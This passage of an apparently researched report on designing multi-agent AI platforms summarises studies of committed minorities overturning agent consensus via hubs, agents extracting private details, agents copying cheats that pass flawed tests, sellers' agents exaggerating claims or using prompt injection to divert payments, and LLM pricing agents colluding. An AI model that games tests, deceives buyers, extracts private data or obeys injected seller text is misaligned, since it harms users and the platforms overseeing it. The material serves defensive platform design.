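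The network occasionally changed the outcome as well. With 10,000 GPT-4o agents choosing between "she" and "he", "she" won every run in the fully connected population, while "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had four neighbours. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" never agreed when fully connected, but always did in the two most even networks. When the researchers reshuffled the connections before every interaction, the agents again failed to agree, so agreement had depended on keeping the same neighbours.

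The takeover test began with 10,000 agents that all agreed on one word. The researchers then replaced some of them with a committed minority, agents that always used the other word. They searched for the smallest minority that overturned the agreement in at least half of 200 runs. The table gives the median size of that minority across models and word pairs.

| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
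|---|---|---|
| Best-connected agents | 3% | 6% |
| Random agents | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected agents | 35% | 15% |

The number of connections explains most of these differences. In the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents average 54.8 neighbours, against 8.64 for the whole population, so they account for 2.5% × 54.8 / 8.64, or about 16%, of all places in interactions. The least-connected 35% also account for roughly 16%. Committed agents needed about the same share of interactions wherever they were in the network, but far fewer of them were needed to reach that share when they were hubs.

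Hubs help a population agree quickly, but an attacker who controls them also needs the fewest agents to overturn the agreement. Spreading connections more evenly doubles the number of agents an attacker needs at the best-connected positions, but slightly lowers the number needed at random positions.

A test in a fully connected population would miss the danger from hubs, because every agent has the same position. Such a test can also overstate how well a population resists randomly placed agents. To make Phi-4 agents abandon the word they preferred, the committed minority had to be 28.8% of a fully connected population but only 12.8% of one where everyone had four neighbours. Llama agents showed the reverse, with 23.7% when fully connected and 30.7% with four neighbours, and QwQ agents showed no clear trend.

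The thresholds also varied widely around the medians, depending on the word. For three of QwQ's word pairs, almost the whole population had to be committed to overturn one of the words, yet for two of those pairs, overturning the other word required less than 2%. Agents lose nothing by changing a word, so the thresholds could be different for prices or safety rules. A designer can use 3% as a reason to test hubs, but shouldn't treat it as a safety margin.

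Removing the attackers may not undo the damage. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added committed believers to a population of agents until it adopted a claim. When they gradually removed those believers, every agent kept the belief. The effect was strongest for the least plausible claims.

### How private information leaks

Agents can also use their connections to extract information. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a small team an invented document containing personal details. Another agent tried to obtain them over ten rounds by presenting its questions as part of the shared task. The table shows the percentage of details it recovered in teams of six, averaged over different positions for the two agents.

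| Network | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Star with its outer agents joined in a ring | 23.6% | 2.6% |
| Star | 23.2% | 2.2% |
| Ring | 17.0% | 3.3% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 2.4% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 2.2% |

With Llama, the fully connected team leaked about twice as much as the chain. GPT-4o leaked much less on every network, and most of the differences between networks were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The choice of model therefore affected leakage more than the choice of network did.

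Distance between agents had a larger effect than the network's overall shape. When the agent with the document was at one end of a chain of Llama agents, its immediate neighbour recovered 21.8% of the details and the agent at the far end recovered 1.3%. In a star, an outer agent recovered 30.8% when the hub had the document but only 12.8% when another outer agent had it, so a hub is a poor place to keep private information.

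Most of the leakage happened in the first two or three rounds, so ending a discussion early, which helps against errors, would do little to prevent it. Times and places leaked most often, while official identity numbers almost never did. The teams had only four to six agents, so these percentages may not apply to a large platform, where an attacker could also approach many agents at once.

### Keeping cheats out of the shared record

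Catching a cheat does not stop other agents from learning it. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated, probably because it showed them how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance only reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

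One remedy is to withhold rejected code from other agents. Nobody has tested this in Vaid's setting, and Vaid names it as a question for future research. Withholding the code would also hide honest failed attempts that teammates might learn from. A platform could instead publish a short description of why the work failed, without the code, but this is also untested.

To withhold cheats, the platform has to catch them before teammates see them. Hu and colleagues tested separate checking agents that approved or rejected code before its release. These blocked most cheats, but even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. Most checkers also let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the flawed test, so the platform should hide that result from them. Vaid's suggestion to accept work only after it passes hidden tests seems sensible, but the experiments did not include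 it.

Early checks matter more when agents share memory. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that attacks are much harder to undo once they involve memory and network connections.

### Letting honest agents warn others

Warnings have better experimental support. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. In small teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

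The timing and placement of warnings made a large difference. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. A note from an honest agent inside the record had almost no effect. Honest agents therefore need a separate channel, and the platform should give them time to use it before accepting any work.

An operator can also warn agents in advance. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that spread because agents that adopt them try to convert others. Agents became almost immune when their standing instructions included a brief warning about such ideas.

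The warnings in these experiments were truthful, but on an open platform an attacker could post false ones to discredit honest work. Microsoft reports that attackers in its tests took over the agents' process for checking each other's claims and used it to reinforce falsehoods. Letting only vetted agents issue warnings might reduce this risk, but none of these experiments tested this restriction.

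### Limiting reach and guarding hubs

Some direct evidence supports limiting whose work and messages an agent can see. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideas spread much less in teams of six when the first carrier could contact only one other agent. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because the researchers had developed the ideas in teams where the carrier could contact everyone. The leakage experiment also supports placing sensitive agents several steps away from unvetted ones.

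Limits on visibility work best if they keep agents from seeing any cheating. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests, cutting the number of examples from ten to three lowered copying by Claude Opus 4.7 from 85% to 52%, but a single accepted cheat was enough to get most of Vaid's agents to copy it. A shared record that everyone reads can therefore make a limited network ineffective, because it can expose every agent to the same cheat.

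The evidence for protecting hubs is less direct. Passaro and colleagues showed that an attacker can take over hubs with few resources, but did not test a defence. Their results suggest reserving hubs for agents that the operator controls or has vetted. They also suggest limiting how many interactions a hub can have in a given time, since the hub's advantage came from interacting so often.

Another option is to rotate agents through the hub positions. If rotation were fast and random, a committed minority's share of interactions would be close to its share of the population. By the calculation above, an attacker might then need about 16% of agents instead of 3%. This is only an estimate, because Passaro and colleagues reshuffled connections without changing how many each agent had, and measured only how agents reached agreement. Rotation would also give every hostile agent a turn at the centre,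 where it could collect private information.

A platform can also make its hubs harder to find. *Illusion* (2026) proposes adding fake connections that carry fake messages, to mislead attackers who try to map the network. This would not help against an attacker who already occupies a hub.

### Choosing models that resist

Choosing a model that rarely copies cheating may limit its spread more than any change to the network, because models differ so much. But a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat in Vaid's tests, while every OpenAI model copied it to some extent. In Hu and colleagues' tests, which used different cheats, the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied 74% of the time after seeing five examples and GPT-5.5 only 0.2%.

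Even GPT-5.5 became less resistant to cheating when it could try again. After receiving feedback from the tests, it cheated on up to 29.5% of the tasks where its first attempt had failed. A designer should therefore test the exact model version over several attempts, while letting it see other agents' graded work.

Whether an agent takes up an idea also depends on the idea. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted an ideology of AI supremacy but readily took up a campaign for whales and wrote code for translating whale calls. A test that used only harmful ideas would have missed that the model could be influenced.

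If only some of the available models resist, it makes sense to use those models as the hubs and to check work. No experiment has measured how much protection this gives, but it would be fairly easy to test by rearranging the same mix of models within one network.

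## Setting up search and matching between buying and selling agents

A marketplace exists to promote cooperation through trades that leave both the buyer and the seller better off. If a part costs a supplier $6 to make and is worth $10 to a factory, a sale at $8 leaves each of them $2 better off. In the evolutionary model, selection never favours cooperation when buyers deal only with sellers, but that result applies to help that leaves the giver worse off, whereas both sides gain from the trade itself. The difficulty is finding the right partner and making sure that the partner delivers.

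### Who may contact whom

In Project Deal, any agent could approach any other. At the other extreme, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated market whose agents can message and trade only with their direct neighbours. Agents limited in this way can easily miss a good partner. If one seller in ten has what a buyer needs, a buyer connected to four random sellers has a 34% chance of reaching at least one such seller, compared with 96% for a buyer connected to 30.

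*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a rule between these two. In its simulated market, a buyer's agent could search for any seller and message it, but sellers' agents could not start a conversation. This rule spares buyers unwanted messages, and it needs no channel between sellers, who could use one to coordinate prices.

### How close agents come to the best purchases

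Bansal and colleagues ran markets with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and with 100 customers and 300 businesses. The businesses were invented Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched, asked questions and paid for one of the offers that sellers' agents sent. Each purchase received a score:

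utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it doesn't. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. A customer who wants outdoor seating and a dish that costs $11 on average scores 12 by paying $10 at a restaurant with both, but −9 by paying $9 at one without outdoor seating. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores. In the ideal outcome, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all their requirements.

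The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models, all released in 2024 or 2025. When the platform gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to ideal welfare. Welfare was lower when agents had to write their own search queries and page through lists of ten results. Even so, the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but nothing about the extras. The better agents could therefore question sellers and choose well, but had more trouble finding the right sellers.

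### How many options to show

More search results made the agents' purchases worse. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from three to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its outcomes.

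Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads agents to start more conversations with unsuitable sellers. These conversations add to the text the model has to track and make an early offer more likely to be poor. A designer can still let buyers reach every seller, but should start with a short list and let the agent ask for more. The short list has to be good, because an agent cannot choose a seller that the search leaves out. The models they tested are now old, so it makes sense to test several list lengths with current ones.

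### Which offer comes first

The order in which offers arrived had an even larger effect. Agents chose the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. In the least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Taking the first offer costs a buyer money only if some offers are better than others. For example, if three suitable sellers ask $10, $11 and $12 and answer in random order, an agent that always takes the first offer pays $11 on average instead of $10. Sellers would also have more reason to answer quickly than to lower their prices.

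The order of search results mattered much less. When three businesses were identical, the stronger models chose each about equally often. One small model, however, chose the last one listed 57% to 67% of the time. Agents seem to compare options better when they see them together than when offers arrive one by one.

Newer experiments partly support this. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels shown side by side, and presented each choice in both orders. Five small models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, while the more capable ones generally weighed price and quality. However, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers still strongly favour options that come first.

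A platform could therefore collect offers until a deadline and show them together in random order. This would remove the reward for speed, though Bansal and colleagues did not test it. Keeping the offers sealed until the deadline could also help, since the first offer influenced the opening offers of agents on the other side of the market in the simulated trading in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026). Instead of using random order, a platform may want to list cheaper sellers first, partly to make it harder for sellers to keep prices high together.

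### Trading for real people

Project Deal's software gave agents turns at random, which avoided races to answer first. But some agents were still better at bargaining than others. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

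People hardly noticed the difference. They gave Opus deals an average fairness rating of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues, so businesses might watch their agents' results more closely. But a platform should not rely on complaints to find out that some agents are getting poor deals. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) adds that recommendations that look good can make people less inclined to explore other options themselves.

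### Letting the platform assign partners

A platform can ask agents to rank possible partners and then assign the pairs, instead of leaving agents to search and bargain. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance. Suppose buyers A, B and C each need a repair on Monday, and sellers X, Y and Z each have time for one job. Prices are already fixed, and each agent ranks the other side as follows.

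| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | X | Y | Z |
| Buyer B | Y | X | Z |
| Buyer C | X | Y | Z |
| Seller X | B | A | C |
| Seller Y | A | B | C |
| Seller Z | A | B | C |

The platform's software then works through the rankings:

1. Each buyer asks its first choice. A and C ask X, which prefers A, so it holds A's request and rejects C. B asks Y, which holds B's request.
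2. C asks Y, its second choice. Y prefers B and rejects C.
3. C asks Z, which has no other request and holds C's. No buyer is left without a seller, so the pairs become final: A with X, B with Y, and C with Z.

These pairs are stable, meaning that no buyer and seller would both prefer each other to their current partners. C would rather have X or Y, but both have a buyer they like better. If X had accepted the first request it received, and C's agent had been the fastest, X would have ended up with C. A and X would then both have had a reason to leave their partners for each other. Under deferred acceptance, the order in which requests arrive makes no difference, because sellers hold requests instead of accepting them immediately.

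The procedure depends on honest rankings. Buyers cannot gain by misstating theirs, because they make the requests, but sellers sometimes can. Suppose seller X falsely ranks C above A. In the first step, it holds C's request and rejects A. A asks Y, which prefers A and drops B. B asks X, which drops C, and C ends up with Z as before. X now has B, its true first choice, while A and B have their second choices instead of their first.

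The economist Alvin Roth proved that no procedure can always produce stable pairs and also make honesty the best strategy for both sides. A platform that wants to protect buyers should therefore have the buyers' agents make the requests. If the rankings are honest, this also gives each buyer the best partner it could have in any stable set of pairs.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, 2026) compared deferred acceptance with free negotiation in markets of five agents on each side, running on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each combination of model, preferences and setting 100 times. Deferred acceptance produced stable pairs in at least 86% of runs in every combination. When the platform paired agents at random to negotiate, the figure never exceeded 60%. When agents chose whom to contact, it was mostly below 70%, although it reached 99% or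 100% in a few combinations.

The agents stated their true rankings about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. When acceptances became final immediately, the agents misstated their rankings much more often and frequently gained from it. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions, even though the rules were the same.

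These results provide little evidence about dishonest sellers, because only the agents making requests submitted rankings. Deferred acceptance needs terms that agents can rank before they are paired, so it suits standard jobs better than purchases that require bargaining. An agent that chooses poorly from 100 options may also rank them poorly, so the platform may need to give it a shortlist.

Agents have less to do in an auction, because each one only has to submit a bid. In a first-price auction, the agent with the best bid wins and pays what it bid. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports that welfare losses in simulated agent markets were often much smaller than the theoretical worst case.

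### When sellers describe themselves

Whether agents search or submit rankings, they need accurate information about sellers. Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews and warnings that competitors' food was unsafe. Other businesses used prompt injection, text written to look like instructions to the model. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but several of them worked on GPT-4o and two of the small models. Prompt injection often led these models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

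Sellers' agents can mislead buyers even without instructions to deceive. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up a market of ten real software tools that collect data from Amazon. Buyers' agents, running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, chose a tool to answer each of 360 questions. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer. Before each of 19 rounds, the sellers' agents could rewrite their tools' descriptions, and their only goal was to get their tools chosen more often.

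When buyers saw the original tool descriptions, 87% to 89% of their choices were tools that could answer. All five seller models added claims about data that their tools mostly failed to return, but buyers did about as well as before with four of the models. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the buyers' success rate fell to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from choosing at random. About half of the claims from Gemini's sellers had no support in the sample output they had seen, and the sellers copied each other until their descriptions looked alike.

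Buyers in these markets mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. Shuffling the list for every question kept any seller from securing the top position, but it did not help buyers find a tool that worked. Adding a sentence that told Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools returned greatly reduced their exaggeration. A platform cannot rely on this, because sellers write their own agents' instructions.

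### Records that buyers can check

The operator of such a platform can see what each tool returns, and Tang and colleagues propose showing this record next to the seller's description. A shared record lets buyers avoid a bad seller they have never dealt with, so it can discourage cheating even if no buyer ever returns.

Suppose a seller earns $10 from an honest sale and $30 from cheating a buyer, and expects 20 more buyers who will each buy once. Without records, it earns $600 by cheating them all and only $200 by being honest. Now suppose the first cheated buyer's complaint goes into a public record, and a share *r* of later buyers check it and stay away. A seller that always cheats then earns

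30 × (1 + 19 × (1 − *r*))

This comes to $315 if half the buyers check the record and $87 if 90% do. Honesty earns more than always cheating if more than about 70% of buyers check. But a seller that expects only two more buyers gains by cheating even if everyone checks, so the platform may also need to hold payment until buyers have received what they ordered.

The record also has to measure the right thing. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market of 100 agents with ratings and public profiles, where a deal counted as completed once both sides confirmed it. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, took turns running 20 of the agents for a simulated week.

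Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these sellers agreed to counted as completed even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the agents were told to exploit other traders, this share rose to 33.4%. But the overall completion rate fell only from 86% to 83%, so a buyer who looked only at that rate would have seen little sign of the cheating.

Inspections would make a better record. Instructions to exploit others raised the agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. When the researchers recalculated the earnings assuming that buyers who inspected a bad item would refuse it, the average was about $18 with or without those instructions. Some misconduct is also easy to block directly. All five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers, even under ordinary instructions. The simulated platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted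 an offer, but a real platform could.

Records help only if buyers' agents act on them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), even in a market with reputations, some self-interested buyers kept going to sellers when they would have earned more by not buying. A designer should therefore test whether sellers with bad records lose customers. Records of delivery can leave out prices, because rival sellers could use them to check that everyone is keeping prices high.

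Good records may also concentrate trade among a few established sellers, since new sellers don't have a record yet. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for agents, measures this concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of sellers' squared market shares. Four sellers with equal shares give an index of 0.25. If one of them takes 70% of sales and the others 10% each, the index rises to 0.52. A platform could respond to such a rise by reserving a place for a newer seller on each buyer's shortlist.

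## How selling agents come to keep prices high without agreeing to

Even when a platform matches every buyer with a suitable seller, buyers can pay too much because the sellers may all keep their prices high. In the earlier market with four sellers, any of them could earn more in one round by undercutting the others. But the same sellers meet again in the next round, when the others can cut their prices too. A seller that expects this has a reason to keep its price high, even if it has never communicated with its rivals.

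### Why undercutting may not pay

Economists model this as a repeated game. Suppose all four sellers charge the monopoly price, and if one undercuts the others, they retaliate by charging the competitive price from the next round on. A seller's profit in any round is then one of three amounts:

- *C* while all four keep the price high
- *D* in the round when it undercuts the others
- *N* in each round of retaliation

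Undercutting gains the seller *D* − *C* once and costs it *C* − *N* in every later round. Those later losses matter more to a patient seller, whose discount factor (the value today of a dollar of profit in the next round) is close to 1.

A platform can weaken the threat of retaliation by changing who competes with whom. Suppose that in each round, with probability *r*, it replaces all of the seller's rivals with others that do not know about the undercutting and start at the high price. Retaliation then continues from one round to the next with probability 1 − *r*. If *x* stands for the discount factor multiplied by (1 − *r*), the expected cost of retaliation is

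(*C* − *N*) × (*x* + *x*² + *x*³ + …) = (*C* − *N*) × *x* / (1 − *x*)

Undercutting does not pay if this cost is at least *D* − *C*, which simplifies to

discount factor × (1 − *r*) ≥ (*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *N*)

In the four-seller market, *C* is 0.201 and *N* is 0.081. The most profitable undercutting price is about 1.61, which earns 0.355, so the right-hand side is about 0.56. With a discount factor of 0.95 and no replacement, a seller that undercuts gains 0.15 at once and loses about 2.3 later. For undercutting to be profitable, the platform would have to replace the rivals in more than about 41% of rounds. If sellers change prices every minute, they hardly discount the next round, which raises the threshold only to 44%.

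### Replacing partners can also end useful cooperation

The same condition applies to the donation game, where *D* is *b*, *C* is *b* − *c* and *N* is zero, so the right-hand side becomes *c*/*b*. With a discount factor of 0.95, help worth three times its cost continues unless the platform replaces partners in more than about 65% of rounds. For help worth only 1.5 times its cost, the limit is about 30% of rounds, well below the rate at which the sellers' high price fails.

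A platform that reshuffles agents to break up collusion may therefore lose useful cooperation before the collusion ends. It can avoid this by showing new partners each agent's record of conduct, so that they know who has refused to help. Like the delivery records described earlier, these records should leave out prices.

These illustrative figures assume that retaliation ends only if the platform replaces the rivals, and that it replaces them all at once. If it replaced them one at a time, the others would still remember. Some indirect evidence supports the idea. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which pricing programs had learned to keep prices high together. When the programs met opponents they had not trained with, prices became competitive.

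### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this behaviour by trial and error. The sellers in the study used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table estimating how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given the prices in the last round. The program updates one estimate after each round. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

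In markets with two sellers, the programs captured 70% to 90% of the gap between competitive and joint-monopoly profit. This share is called the collusion index. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. With three or four sellers, collusion was weaker but still substantial.

Two further tests suggest the threat of retaliation mattered. With a discount factor of 0.35, too low for the threat to work in theory, the index fell to 16%, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from the limited set of prices the programs could choose. Programs with no memory, which could not retaliate, also gained little. But learning typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds, too many to be practical for most real sellers.

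Language models can keep prices high without this training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could see past prices but could not communicate, and their instructions said to maximize long-run profit without mentioning collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level. The paper's August 2026 version reports the same result with the much newer GPT-5.2.

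Small changes in the prompt's wording had a large effect on pricing. Agents whose prompt repeated that profit was the goal earned close to monopoly profits. Agents whose prompt mentioned that a lower price usually sells more charged less, though still more than the competitive price. When asked, the first group also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from what the prompt emphasized.

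Fish and colleagues also tested whether fear of a price war kept prices up. They returned to earlier points in the games, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose its price again. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This shows that such a plan can raise prices, but not how often it does so in ordinary play. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

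### How the number of sellers matters

In theory, collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, because a seller that undercuts the others can take customers from more rivals. In this market, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents running on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, each told to use a discount factor of 0.95. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. The percentages they published in January 2026 are all relative to the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers are added, so the table also shows each result relative to the competitive price for the same number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

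| Sellers | Price reached | Published rise | Competitive price for this many sellers | Rise above that price | Monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 1.92 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 2.05 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 2.10 |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price of 2.00, perhaps because a round number is easy to settle on. Adding a fourth and fifth seller helped buyers, but less than the published figures suggest. Even with five sellers, the lowest price in the final round averaged about 15% above the competitive level.

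Collusion seems to have weakened because the agents had trouble finding a common price. The repeated-game condition does not explain it, since a discount factor of 0.95 is high enough to sustain collusion in all four markets. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542, while five never settled. A market with four or five sellers may therefore not be safe, since agents with more time or a better way to coordinate might collude as three did here.

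### Which differences between sellers weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues also found that a patient selling agent paired with one that cared only about the current round charged 10% above the competitive price on average, compared with 22% for two patient agents. The impatient agent had no reason to give up current profit for later gains.

When one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices, the rise was 7%. Their model explains why. If a rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ (rho), the discount factor has to be at least

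(*D* − *C*) / (*D* − *C* + ρ × (*C* − *N*))

In the two-seller market, a rival that notices half of all undercuts raises the required discount factor from 0.39 to about 0.56.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program also kept prices from settling, and they ended 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Model size, however, made almost no difference. A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version reached a price 21% above the competitive level, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

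Such differences between agents may not protect buyers when the agents use other models. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the average price to 2.00, and giving the agents unequal information lowered it to 2.09, but both averages were still above the monopoly price.

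Lee tested another kind of difference by running the four sellers in a market on models from different companies. All the sellers had the same instructions and information. The models were the cheapest that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, with reasoning set as low as possible. Each combination of models ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the table shows averages over the last 50 rounds.

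| Models running the four sellers | Collusion index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

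The all-GPT market has a negative index because prices in most runs drifted far above the monopoly level, not because the sellers competed.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result depended on which models were present. Gemini always opened at 3.00, above the average opening price of each of the other three models, and adding it to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

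The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues lowered prices by changing sellers' goals, the information they had or how they learned. Lee kept goals and information the same and changed only the model. That is closer to the comparison of model sizes, which made little difference. So a platform should not count on sellers to compete just because they buy their models from different companies.

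In Lee's mixed markets, the sellers that kept prices up often earned less than the others. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Charging slightly less gave each DeepSeek seller extra profit equal to about a quarter of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. A platform that looked for the seller profiting most from collusion would probably miss the one that had set the high price.

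### Petrol stations in Germany

Assad and colleagues (2024) found the 28% rise in margins at German petrol stations mentioned earlier. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that margins rose when both stations in an area adopted pricing software. Margins did not change at stations with no local competitor. Lee adds that margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted it.

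This pattern is consistent with the programs responding to each other. If the software had simply helped each station judge what its customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. But the study cannot show how the programs responded to each other, and companies rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

### High prices without retaliation

Some researchers think the simulated programs charge high prices because they learn badly, rather than because undercutting would trigger retaliation. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who found that prices can look collusive when programs have not experimented enough. According to Bichler and colleagues, later work by Abada and others found no collusion among Q-learning programs that kept experimenting enough. Bichler and colleagues also cite a study in which Q-learning programs reached high prices even with no memory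 of past prices, so retaliation cannot be the only cause.

Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by checking whether either program could have earned more by changing its strategy. In the settings they studied most closely, neither could in about half of the sessions, so the programs in those sessions had no profitable price cut left to make. The average loss from not switching to a better strategy was only about 0.2%.

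More advanced learning methods may be less likely to keep prices high. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) found that programs using neural networks generally charged prices closer to the competitive level than Q-learning programs did. Pairing two different neural-network methods tended to lower prices further.

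Retaliation also seems to explain only part of why language models keep prices high. In the first 30 rounds of Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude sellers cut their price about half the time in the round after a rival newly undercut them. Later they did so only about 20% of the time and rarely changed their prices. Prices may have stayed high mainly because the sellers had stopped looking for better ones.

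A platform that replaces rivals removes the threat of retaliation, but this does not help if sellers aren't trying to undercut each other in the first place. It could even raise prices, because when sellers had no price history, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price.

### Who chose the settings

Carissimo and colleagues argue that highly collusive prices arise only if someone has chosen the programs' settings jointly. They simulated pairs of Q-learning sellers with 1,000 possible settings each, covering how fast a program learns, how often it experiments and how much it values the future. They then looked for pairs in which neither designer could earn more by changing its own settings. The only such pair led to erratic prices slightly above the competitive level. On this view, researchers who give both programs the same favourable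 settings are doing what colluding companies would do.

The argument depends on the profits lost to experimentation, so it is strongest for programs that have to learn while they sell and weaker for language models, which are already trained. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high with an ordinary model and a plain instruction to maximize profit. Still, a platform that supplies pricing software to all its sellers could choose their settings jointly, and if it earns a commission on sales, it may gain from higher prices.

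### When coordination lowers prices

Buyers are not always worse off when sellers coordinate. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulated two Q-learning sellers that each set a price and bid for the advertising slot at the top of the search results. Some shoppers looked only at that slot, and the rest compared both sellers.

When all shoppers compared both sellers, the programs charged about 1.70, above the competitive price of 1.47. When many shoppers looked only at the top slot, competing sellers would bid heavily for it and pass the cost on to buyers. The programs learned to bid less, which lowered their costs, and prices fell below the competitive level. The programs were still colluding, but this mainly reduced the platform's advertising income.

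Data from more than 2,000 product searches on Amazon fit this account. In markets where searching was harder for shoppers, prices tended to be lower when sellers used pricing algorithms more. This is a correlation, and Zhao and Berman had to estimate from price patterns which sellers used algorithms.

Whether buyers' agents would benefit in the same way depends on how they shop. Those that compare many sellers resemble the shoppers who paid 1.70, but most agents in the market for data tools took whatever the platform listed first, which makes them more like the shoppers who look only at the top slot.

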